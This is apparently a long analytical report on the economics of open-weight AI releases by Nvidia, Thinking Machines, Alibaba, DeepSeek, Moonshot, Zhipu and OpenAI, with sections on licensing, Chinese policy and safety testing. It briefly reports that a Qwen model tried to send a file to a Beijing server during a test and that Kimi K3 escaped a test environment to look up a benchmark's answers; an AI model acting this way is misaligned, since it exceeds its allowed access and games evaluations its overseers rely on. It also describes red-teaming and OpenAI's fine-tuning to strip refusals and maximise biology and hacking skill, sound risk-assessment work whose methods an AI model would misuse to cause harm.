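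Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports tests of Nemotron on FORTRESS, a set of more than 1,000 prompts that experts wrote to get past models' safeguards. The prompts concern weapons (including chemical, biological and nuclear ones), political violence and crime. Lightning and Super VL gave fewer harmful responses than comparable models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. Further training by Scale reduced Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 15.3.

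Scale sells this kind of training and works with Nvidia, so it has an interest in the result. FORTRESS measures how readily a model gives harmful answers, not how much a person could achieve with its help.

In the same work, Scale trained Lightning to do long research tasks on the web, which raised its scores by 7 to 11 points on each of four tests. Tests of the version Nvidia released would not show this improvement.

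Nvidia has recently put more work into managing risk, mainly for companies that use its models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) describes guidance that Nvidia wrote with Microsoft in October 2026 on the risks businesses take on with open-weight models. In December, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a collection of tests and training methods. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), Cisco contributed tools for security and protecting personal data, and the research company Goodfire is working on ways to detect harmful intent inside a model.

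In related tests, Scale checked whether Bolt would sort job applicants by religion, immigration status or age. The original model refused only 8% of such requests, and further training raised this to 59%. Scale also tried to trick Bolt into running up its owner's computing bill. Problems like these could put customers off, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to fix them. It has less reason to prevent harm to people who buy nothing from Nvidia or its customers.

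### What could make Nvidia hold a model back

Nvidia sells access to Nemotron, but so do other companies, and access is a minor business next to chips. Under the release rule, Nvidia therefore loses few sales of access by publishing the weights. It released Ultra, the largest model in the Nemotron 3 family, on the same terms as the smaller ones that followed. Unlike Meta, which kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed for its own customers, Nvidia has not held back a stronger Nemotron 3 model.

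This could change if Nvidia began to earn a large income from selling access to its models or from its own applications. Nvidia might also hold back a model that was unusually good at designing chips, because AMD and others could use it to compete with Nvidia's main product.

Nvidia may also prefer free models that are good enough to attract new users without ruining its largest customers. The developers of closed models buy enormous numbers of chips and pay for them partly with income from selling access to their models. If a free Nemotron matched their best models, they might earn less and buy fewer chips. Nvidia would still gain if new users bought more than these developers cut back, but it could lose otherwise.

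A serious attack carried out with Nemotron could also hurt Nvidia, through lawsuits or stricter rules on chips. The company needs the US government's permission to export its most advanced chips to some countries, so it has a lot to lose from a political reaction. This risk is Nvidia's only commercial reason to withhold a dangerous model, and it applies only if Nvidia expects people to trace the harm to its model.

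Companies that sell access to their models have a financial reason to keep them closed, even if they miss a danger in releasing one. Nvidia has no income from closed models to protect, so keeping a dangerous model closed depends much more on how well it assesses the risk.

### Thinking Machines and the cost of Inkling

Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, also sells a complement to open weights, but it has no chip business to pay for training. Its service, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune models without managing the computers. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) described it nine months before the company had a model of its own. Customers pay by the amount of text they process and can download the fine-tuned weights, according to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*.

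In July 2026 the company released Inkling, which has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion at a time, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Willison quotes the company as saying that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today" but is a good base for customization, partly because it is available on Tinker. This closely matches the complement account, since the company promoted the free model as a reason to use Tinker, its paid service.

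Tinker already worked with free models from Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Moonshot, so Inkling has to bring in business that those models would not have brought. Inkling was also a large project. Raschka notes that the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens and then collected more than 30 million practice attempts at tasks. If the project cost $200 million and the company kept 40% of Tinker's revenue after paying for computing, it would need $500 million of extra Tinker sales to recover the cost. Competitors can also offer fine-tuning of Inkling, which makes this harder.

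Thinking Machines reduced the work of developing its open-weight model, Inkling, by using data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It trained Inkling on Nvidia's systems, so Nvidia made money from the model without developing it.

Thinking Machines is already training more powerful successors. If it offered one only through Tinker, it could still sell fine-tuning while preventing competitors from hosting the model. But customers would lose one of Tinker's attractions, the ability to take their customized weights elsewhere. Thinking Machines therefore has a stronger commercial reason than Nvidia to close its best model, whatever its safety tests find.

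## Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu: four business models behind Chinese open weights

Nvidia and Thinking Machines are unusual among American developers because they release very large models. Most of the biggest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, according to RedMonk. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) made many of them. All four work under the same government but earn money in different ways, so comparing them helps show whether state policy or complements better explain why they release models. If complements were the main reason, Alibaba should be the most willing to release, because it has by far the largest business that a free model could help.

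| Company | Models | Main business | Recent large model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Access to its models, with a hedge fund behind it | V4.1-Flash | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Subscriptions and access to its models | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Zhipu | GLM | Installing models for customers, and access | GLM-5.3 | Open |

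### Alibaba: small models free, the largest on its own cloud

Alibaba is China's leading cloud company, so it earns money when people rent its computers to run AI. RedMonk argues that Alibaba has developed models more aggressively than Amazon and Microsoft partly to bring business to its cloud. At a company conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu said he wanted Alibaba's Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era. Android is Google's free phone software, which brings people to Google's paid services.

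Unlike Nvidia, which usually earns money whichever cloud company runs a model, Alibaba earns money only if the customer chooses Alibaba's cloud. If it gives away a model that needs a data center, it also helps every other cloud company. Alibaba can avoid this by keeping the model closed or by restricting who may resell it, and it has done both.

Jordamøn (2026) traces the closed models back to Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba launched in the same month as Wu's speech. Around the start of April 2026, Alibaba launched three more closed models within three days. In August, it published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had opened a model of its top class. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a few weeks earlier, which probably reduced what Alibaba could earn by keeping a similar model closed.

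People who download Qwen3.8-Max get fewer features than Alibaba's cloud customers do. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, the downloadable version handles only text. The cloud version also accepts images, comes with built-in tools and can read much longer documents by default.

The license protects Alibaba's cloud too. A company that sells access to models needs a separate license if its total revenue exceeds $50 million over any twelve months, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) explains. The same applies to companies that sell AI assistants for work, a market in which Alibaba offers QwenWork and Qoder. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) describes these terms as a way to stop others from building a competing platform on Alibaba's research.

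On November 16, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which is the same size as the model it had opened in August, but kept the weights closed. Customers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that Alibaba would open only the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, one after another. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on December 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Alibaba designed it to run on users' own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

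The split by size makes commercial sense. Alibaba would earn little from hosting a model that runs on a good laptop, but the free model gets programmers used to Qwen, and some of them will later need something stronger. eWeek describes the small Qwen3.8 model as a way to win such customers, who then have to use Alibaba's cloud or, once they are large enough, negotiate with the company. Alibaba therefore gives away the models that are least useful to rival clouds and keeps those that customers must rent computers to run. This fits the complement account, but only because the complement is Alibaba's own cloud and not computing in general.

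### DeepSeek: a permissive license and a founder with other reasons

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's backing. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He described open source as more a matter of culture than of business. He said DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that doing so earned the company respect and helped it attract talented people. He also said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models.

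DeepSeek has kept to this so far. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion weights, under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model (Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). An improved version followed on October 17, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). Any cloud company can sell access to V4.1-Flash without paying DeepSeek.

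DeepSeek's open releases are hard to explain with complements, because the company sells access to the same model that it gives away. It may lose fewer sales than one would expect, since its prices are so low that other hosts would struggle to charge much less. Outside peak hours, it charges $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output. At those rates, a job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output would cost $0.27, compared with $2.40 for Qwen4-Max. DeepSeek can charge so little partly because the model uses only 8 billion weights at a time to read and 16 billion to write (DeepSeek, 2026), though anyone who downloads the weights gets the same design.

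Liang's explanation is therefore more plausible than it would be for Meta or Nvidia, which have clear commercial reasons to release models. Alderson wrote in *Open weights are quietly closing up* (2026) that licenses were generally becoming stricter, but that DeepSeek's had become more permissive. DeepSeek would not need permissive licenses just to recruit researchers, who can also admire its technical reports. Because a hedge fund backs it, DeepSeek can afford to act on its founder's beliefs for longer than a company that needs the income. RedMonk considers the economics of open weights even less certain for start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot than for developers of closed models.

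V4.1-Pro will be a better test. DeepSeek is withdrawing its larger model, V4-Pro, from its API and sending requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro is ready. If V4.1-Pro can compete with the best closed models, DeepSeek will have much more to lose by publishing it under the MIT license.

### Moonshot and the Kimi K3 license

Moonshot has no cloud or shopping business. It sells subscriptions, applications for programmers and office workers, and API access. Its annual recurring revenue (current subscription and usage income projected over a year) passed $100 million in early March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). The release rule suggests that such a company should keep its models closed.

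Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later ones, according to Interconnected. Open weights made Kimi known to American programmers who had never heard of the company. They also let Moonshot reach customers who would not send sensitive data to a Chinese firm.

A shortage of computers gives Moonshot another reason to release its weights. It had to pause new sign-ups when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Earlier that year, business customers had offered to commit tens of millions of dollars to get priority. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less when other companies host its model, as long as they do not push down the price.

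Suppose customers want 100 units of Kimi at $1 each, but Moonshot can supply only 60. If the model is closed, Moonshot earns $60. If it publishes the weights under the MIT license and competition halves the price, it earns $30. If it instead publishes them under a license that requires other hosts to get its permission and pay it 20% of their sales, and the price stays at $1, it earns $60 from its own sales and $8 from theirs. These numbers are invented and leave out running costs, but they show why Moonshot might want to release an open model while restricting who can host it.

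The Kimi K3 license creates roughly this arrangement by requiring large hosting companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* applies this rule to any business that lets outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The rule takes effect at $20 million of revenue, which does not have to come from K3 or even from AI.

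A business does not count as a host if it only passes requests to models that someone else runs, as OpenRouter does, or if it sells a finished product that uses K3 for particular features. A legal software company could therefore use K3 to summarize contracts without an agreement. If the product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, it would have to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Customers who get the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners need neither an agreement nor the name display.

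The display rule dates from Kimi K2 in July 2025, but the hosting rule is new. The table compares these terms with those of the other companies.

| Model | License | Large hosting companies | Large products |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | MIT | No restriction | No restriction |
| GLM-4.5 | MIT | No restriction | No restriction |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Apache 2.0 | No restriction | No restriction |
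| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | No agreement needed | Must display the name |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Agreement needed above $20 million | Must display the name |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Agreement needed above $50 million | Same limit for AI work assistants |

The early prices suggest that Moonshot's approach worked. Willison noted that on the day the weights came out, OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers, and most charged the same as Moonshot. Nagle and Yue had found the same pattern for Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, whereas hosts of DeepSeek-V3 competed on price. Prices on one day are limited evidence, but a host that has to share its revenue with Moonshot has less room to undercut it. In this respect K3 is less of a commodity than an MIT-licensed model of the same quality would be.

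Moonshot has also sought revenue-sharing deals with large American technology companies and signed some with smaller cloud platforms, according to Outlook Business. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models under terms that forbid customers from using them, or their outputs, to build competing AI. The K3 license contains no such ban, so a Databricks customer has less freedom than someone who downloads the weights.

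The hosting rule makes it easier for the US government to cut off Moonshot's income from American hosts. Interconnected points out that the government may find it legally difficult to stop an American company from downloading a free file, but that it has several ways to block an ordinary business transaction such as a contract with a Chinese company.

### Zhipu: installing models on customers' computers

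Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to its prospectus, about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on customers' own systems, and most of the rest came from selling access to them over the internet. It also sells a subscription for programmers.

Zhipu's business of installing models on customers' own computers loses less from open weights than selling access does. A bank that wants a model on its own computers usually has to receive the weights anyway. It pays Zhipu to adapt the company's GLM model, connect it to the bank's software and keep it working. Those services are complements to GLM, and a free model may bring in customers for them. But other companies can install GLM too, and Zhipu has no large business in another field to pay for training.

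Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT license in 2025, and an article on Huxiu lists GLM-5.2 among the openly licensed Chinese models near the frontier. GLM's licensing is therefore closer to that of DeepSeek's models than to that of Kimi K3, although Zhipu, like Moonshot, depends on income from its models.

Zhipu's share price fell 35% when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which suggests that investors doubt Zhipu's services are enough to support the company. If its income came mainly from a strong complement, another free model should have done it little harm, because it could have installed Kimi for its customers instead. Chinese developers were also competing aggressively on price even as their models grew (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). Under these conditions, a company that depends on income from its models may find it hard to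 keep giving away the best ones.

### How much people use Chinese models

Official Chinese sources often cite downloads and usage as evidence that openness works. The figures are large, but they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 10 billion | Downloads of Chinese open-weight models worldwide, all years |
| 41% | Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026 |
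| More than 3 billion | Downloads of Qwen models, according to Alibaba |
| More than 300,000 | Models that others have made from Qwen, according to Alibaba |
| 119.1 trillion | Tokens that Chinese models processed on OpenRouter, November 9 to 15, 2026 |

*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) cites both the OpenRouter figure and the total of 10 billion, which comes from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The 41% comes from Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It is up from the 17.1% that Stanford researchers found for the year to August 2025, when American models had 15.8%.

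Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. One company may download the same model thousands of times because its computers fetch a fresh copy whenever they start, while another may download a model once and serve millions of people. Small models also account for many of the downloads. The Hugging Face page for the open version of Qwen3.8-Max at one point showed only 978 downloads in the previous month.

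Tokens measure use better, but OpenRouter handles a small and unusual share of them. The 119.1 trillion tokens in that week amount to about 17 trillion a day, while People's Daily puts daily use within China at more than 500 trillion. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, which favors cheap ones. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by mid-2026. Few large companies with long contracts could have switched so quickly.

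None of these figures measures income. When another company hosts DeepSeek's model, the tokens count as use of a Chinese model, but DeepSeek earns nothing from them. Moonshot's hosting rule is an attempt to get paid when other companies host its models.

### Whether companies close their models as they catch up

If Chinese companies publish weights only because they are behind, they should stop once they reach the frontier. Moonshot has come closest to it. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that at its launch on October 23, 2026, the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The best models from OpenAI and Google at the time scored 53. Willison noted that no open-weight model had done so well against the frontier before.

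Moonshot released the weights anyway, within two weeks (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). Twelve days later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept it closed. Alibaba itself reported scores of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents complete programming tasks, though Qwen4-Max did better on some other tests. So the model Alibaba kept closed was not clearly better than one people could already download.

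This is hard to reconcile with Habibi's finding that developers tend to close models with a large lead over the open alternatives. Alibaba may have kept Qwen4-Max closed because it is cheap to run. On the company's internal test of office tasks, the average cost fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, and rival clouds would get much of this saving if they could host the model. Alibaba can also sell as much access as it wants on its own cloud, whereas Moonshot needs other companies' computers. The difference between the two companies therefore seems to depend more on their access to computing than on the quality of their models.

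Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, opened the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, and closed its successor three months later. That record doesn't fit a simple pattern of firms closing their models as they catch up either. DeepSeek and Zhipu have not closed their main models as they improved.

Companies have instead found ways to earn more from open models, such as stricter licenses and delays in releasing the weights. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model becomes available, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all. Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3, which made it the only seller of the model while interest was greatest. RedMonk thinks that such delays once allowed time for safety reviews but are now more likely to be commercial.

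Moonshot may still close a later model, especially if it gets enough computers to serve all its customers itself. For now, the evidence supports a weaker version of the prediction, which is that as models become more valuable, companies that need the income put more conditions on using the models but do not necessarily close them.

### What the Chinese government encourages and restricts

The Chinese government supports open models with money and publicity. According to RedMonk, an $8 billion national AI fund helps subsidize companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Xinhua, the state news agency, presents open weights as a way to bring advanced AI to poorer countries, and contrasts them with a Western approach that it says leaves the benefits to a few companies and nations. If developers abroad build on Chinese models, China also gains influence over the tools and technical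 standards they use.

People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, also argues that openness need not reduce income, because companies can sell cloud services, fine-tuning and platforms for AI agents. This complement account fits Alibaba well, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have much smaller businesses of this kind.

State support helps explain why so many Chinese companies publish weights, particularly those with little business reason to. It explains less about which models they release and on what terms. Moonshot and Alibaba were under the same government, but in November 2026 Moonshot's best model was open and Alibaba's was closed.

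That government is also taking more control. In July 2026, policy analysts were already warning that China might change its rules as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*. On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) sets out how the draft would treat different ways of supplying a model abroad:

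- a company that deploys a restricted model on computers overseas would need a license;
- a company that offers access through a website, an app or an API would not;
- technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt;
- other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

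The exemption protects models that people can already download, such as Kimi K3. New models are not public until release, so the simpler process may matter more. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, expect approval for open-source releases to be automatic and consider the alarm about the draft overblown. But the government could turn automatic approval into a real review without a new law, and Brand and Lambert also report the view that it could later use the same framework to regulate Chinese AI more broadly.

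The ministry's draft has not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft was issued. The draft could have influenced Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max, but Alibaba had closed strong models before anyone proposed such controls.

### What the companies promise and publish about dangerous abilities

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with methods such as red teaming, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments do not specify a test result that should stop a release. Zhipu had also signed the international commitments that governments announced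 in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories to those commitments agreed to set limits on severe risks and not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks within the limits.

METR's review of twelve developers' published rules for dangerous models covers none of these four companies. China's binding rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public in China. A national standard calls for such a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. This tests safeguards that someone who downloads a model can remove.

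DeepSeek published a safety assessment of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of GPT-4o, and said that its additional risk controls made its service much safer. It also acknowledged that people could fine-tune the public model to weaken its protections. The better rating therefore applied to DeepSeek's own service, not to every downloaded copy.

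Alibaba's model card for the open version of Qwen3.8-Max gives results from 31 tests of programming, office work and knowledge. None measures how much the model could help with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. Alibaba said more about safety when it launched the closed Qwen4-Max. According to Stan, Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data for finding and fixing software flaws, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures came after scrutiny of earlier models, including a report by the AI company Cohere that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

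Moonshot is the clearest example of a developer weakening a model before release for safety reasons. In August 2026, its Kimi K3 model escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, saying it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

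Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but they left the new model below DeepSeek's, which anyone could already download. Without the cuts, it would have scored higher than DeepSeek's. The decision was about marginal risk, and it probably had a commercial cost, since companies also pay for hacking skills to test their own defenses.

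The comparison has two weaknesses. Someone with the right data could train the missing skills back into the model, and Moonshot's results do not show how much work that would take. The standard also depends on what competitors release. If DeepSeek publishes a more dangerous model, Moonshot could restore some of the skills it removed and still stay below the strongest open alternative.

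## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a seller of access opens a weaker model

Like Moonshot, OpenAI earns money from subscriptions and API access. Moonshot publishes its best models, but OpenAI has chosen a second-tier release, opening a weaker model and keeping its strongest one closed. On August 5, 2025, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it tested the larger model by trying to train it to be as dangerous as possible. Meta had not reported such a test for Llama 3.1.

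### How a weaker free model limits lost sales

Publishers often sell a new novel in hardcover first and release a cheaper paperback later. Eager readers pay the higher price, and the paperback reaches people who would never have paid it. A free AI model can work similarly, except that the firm earns nothing from the free model itself.

Suppose 100 customers would each pay up to $10 for a firm's best model, which costs nothing to run. With no free alternative, the firm charges $10 and earns $1,000. If customers can get a free model worth $4 to them, they will pay at most $6 for the better one. The table shows how the firm's income depends on the best free model available.

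| Best free model | Worth to each customer | Highest price for the paid model | Firm's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10.00 | $1,000 |
| A rival's model | $3.50 | $6.50 | $650 |
| The firm's own weaker model | $4.00 | $6.00 | $600 |
| The firm's own best model | $10.00 | $0 | $0 |

If there are no free models, releasing the weaker model costs the firm $400. If a rival has already released one worth $3.50 to each customer, the release costs the firm only $50. The firm can also recover the loss by improving what it sells. If its next paid model is worth $13 to each customer, it can charge $9 and earn $900, even though its weaker model is free.

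A seller of access therefore loses least when it releases a model only slightly better than the free alternatives and keeps its paid models well ahead. OpenAI was close to this position in August 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had already released strong open-weight models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5, its next closed model, in the same month.

### What OpenAI released and what it kept

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion at a time. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model fits on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs on devices with 16 gigabytes. OpenAI released both under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, which has no revenue or user limits like those Meta and Moonshot use.

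At release, gpt-oss-120b was nearly as good as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper paid models. The Decoder reported that it was rated 2,622 on programming contests, compared with 2,719 for o4-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 62%, while o4-mini scored 69% and o3, a larger paid model, scored 68%. The open models were also more likely to make up facts, as expected of small models with less knowledge of the world.

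OpenAI reported that its gpt-oss models were better at reasoning than open models of similar size. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were several times larger, so a major attraction of the gpt-oss models was how little hardware they needed.

OpenAI risked losing some o4-mini sales, because customers could now get almost the same quality from another host or by running gpt-oss on their own computers. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model, or one that could work with images, still had to pay for access. OpenAI told developers who needed images or built-in tools that its API was the best option. Alibaba later reserved similar features for its cloud.

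### What OpenAI stood to gain

Some organizations cannot or do not want to send their data to OpenAI. Before the release, OpenAI worked with the telecommunications company Orange, the data company Snowflake and the research center AI Sweden on uses such as running the models on an organization's own computers. A hospital that must keep its records in-house would not have bought access, so giving it a free model costs OpenAI no sales.

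OpenAI also earns nothing directly from gpt-oss. The license is free, and OpenAI does not help customers install the models or fix problems with them, the kind of work that provides most of Zhipu's income. Any profit has to come from other products these customers buy from OpenAI. OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with the programming interface for its paid models, so a company can keep sensitive work in-house and send harder tasks to OpenAI without rewriting much of its software.

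OpenAI wrote that open models "complement our hosted models". In the economic sense, gpt-oss is a complement only for customers who use more of the paid models because they have the free one. For a customer who would otherwise have paid for o4-mini, it is a substitute.

OpenAI may soon have another way to serve organizations with sensitive data. In November 2026 it began testing Private Inference, which keeps a customer's requests and answers encrypted on isolated hardware so that OpenAI cannot read them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). If this satisfies enough customers, OpenAI will have less reason to release new weights for them.

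A second motive was to attract developers who were using rivals' open models. Axios reported at the time that DeepSeek's success and changes in Meta's plans had increased concern that Chinese open models would dominate the world market. By April 2026, Hugging Face showed 7.35 million recent downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 4.34 million of gpt-oss-120b, though one user can account for many downloads. OpenAI also used gpt-oss-120b to measure the performance of its own chip in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

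OpenAI also had political reasons. According to Willison, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked online about releasing weights in early 2025, he said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the company's highest priority. On the day of the release, OpenAI promoted the models to readers in Washington in a newsletter, *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025). It also made them part of OpenAI for Countries, a program that helps allied governments build AI infrastructure, according to *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). This could bring in business as well as goodwill, since a government that starts with a free model may later buy other services from OpenAI. A year later, OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open weights, though it was not among the first signers.

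All these motives favor releasing a good model, but none requires it to be OpenAI's best. The income from paid models better explains why OpenAI released a weaker one.

### OpenAI's later open models

OpenAI has since released several specialized models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two versions of gpt-oss that check messages against a content policy the developer writes. OpenAI has also published circuit-sparsity, a research model with 0.4 billion weights, and Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal information in text. LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists the filter under Apache 2.0.

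Privacy Filter is a better example of a complement than gpt-oss. A company could run it on its own computers to remove names and addresses from text, then send the rest to a paid model. This makes the paid models usable for more work without replacing them.

In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page still described gpt-oss-120b as the company's most powerful open model. OpenAI lists nine releases from July to early November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, and none is an open-weight model. The gap between the models OpenAI sells and those it gives away has therefore grown considerably.

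### The worst-case study

Most developers had tested open-weight models as released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and their OpenAI colleagues investigated what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. They took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it further in two ways. First, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. Then they tried to make one version as good as possible at biology tasks relevant to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another as good as possible at hacking exercises.

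The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. It compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, using a version of o3 that did not refuse requests for the biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level in its safety rules at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

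| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Diagnosing problems in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
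| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than R1 |

The released model scored zero on the written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The modified version exceeded the expert baseline of 20% on those questions, but it remained below the expert baseline of 54% at finding errors in lab procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for that skill.

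Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which suggests that an attacker might get much of the benefit without spending millions. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved the data, so this reduction seems to have done little to limit what the model could do.

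The hacking results were much weaker. Training improved the model's score on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them unnoticed on someone else's live system would be much harder.

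The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them. The team wrote that these results, along with other evidence, contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### Weak points in the test

A model slightly weaker than o3 was not necessarily far below the High threshold. According to METR (2025), one of three outside groups that reviewed the method, o3 was close to that threshold and had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it launched in July 2025, as High in biology.

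The team probably understated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because it used fairly small training sets and simple tools and did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. It also did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. The study relied mainly on harmless questions that stand in for steps in an attack, and it did not measure uplift.

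METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. It fully carried out five of the six that METR considered most urgent, including using better data to train the model to find errors in lab procedures. The sixth was to set clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them.

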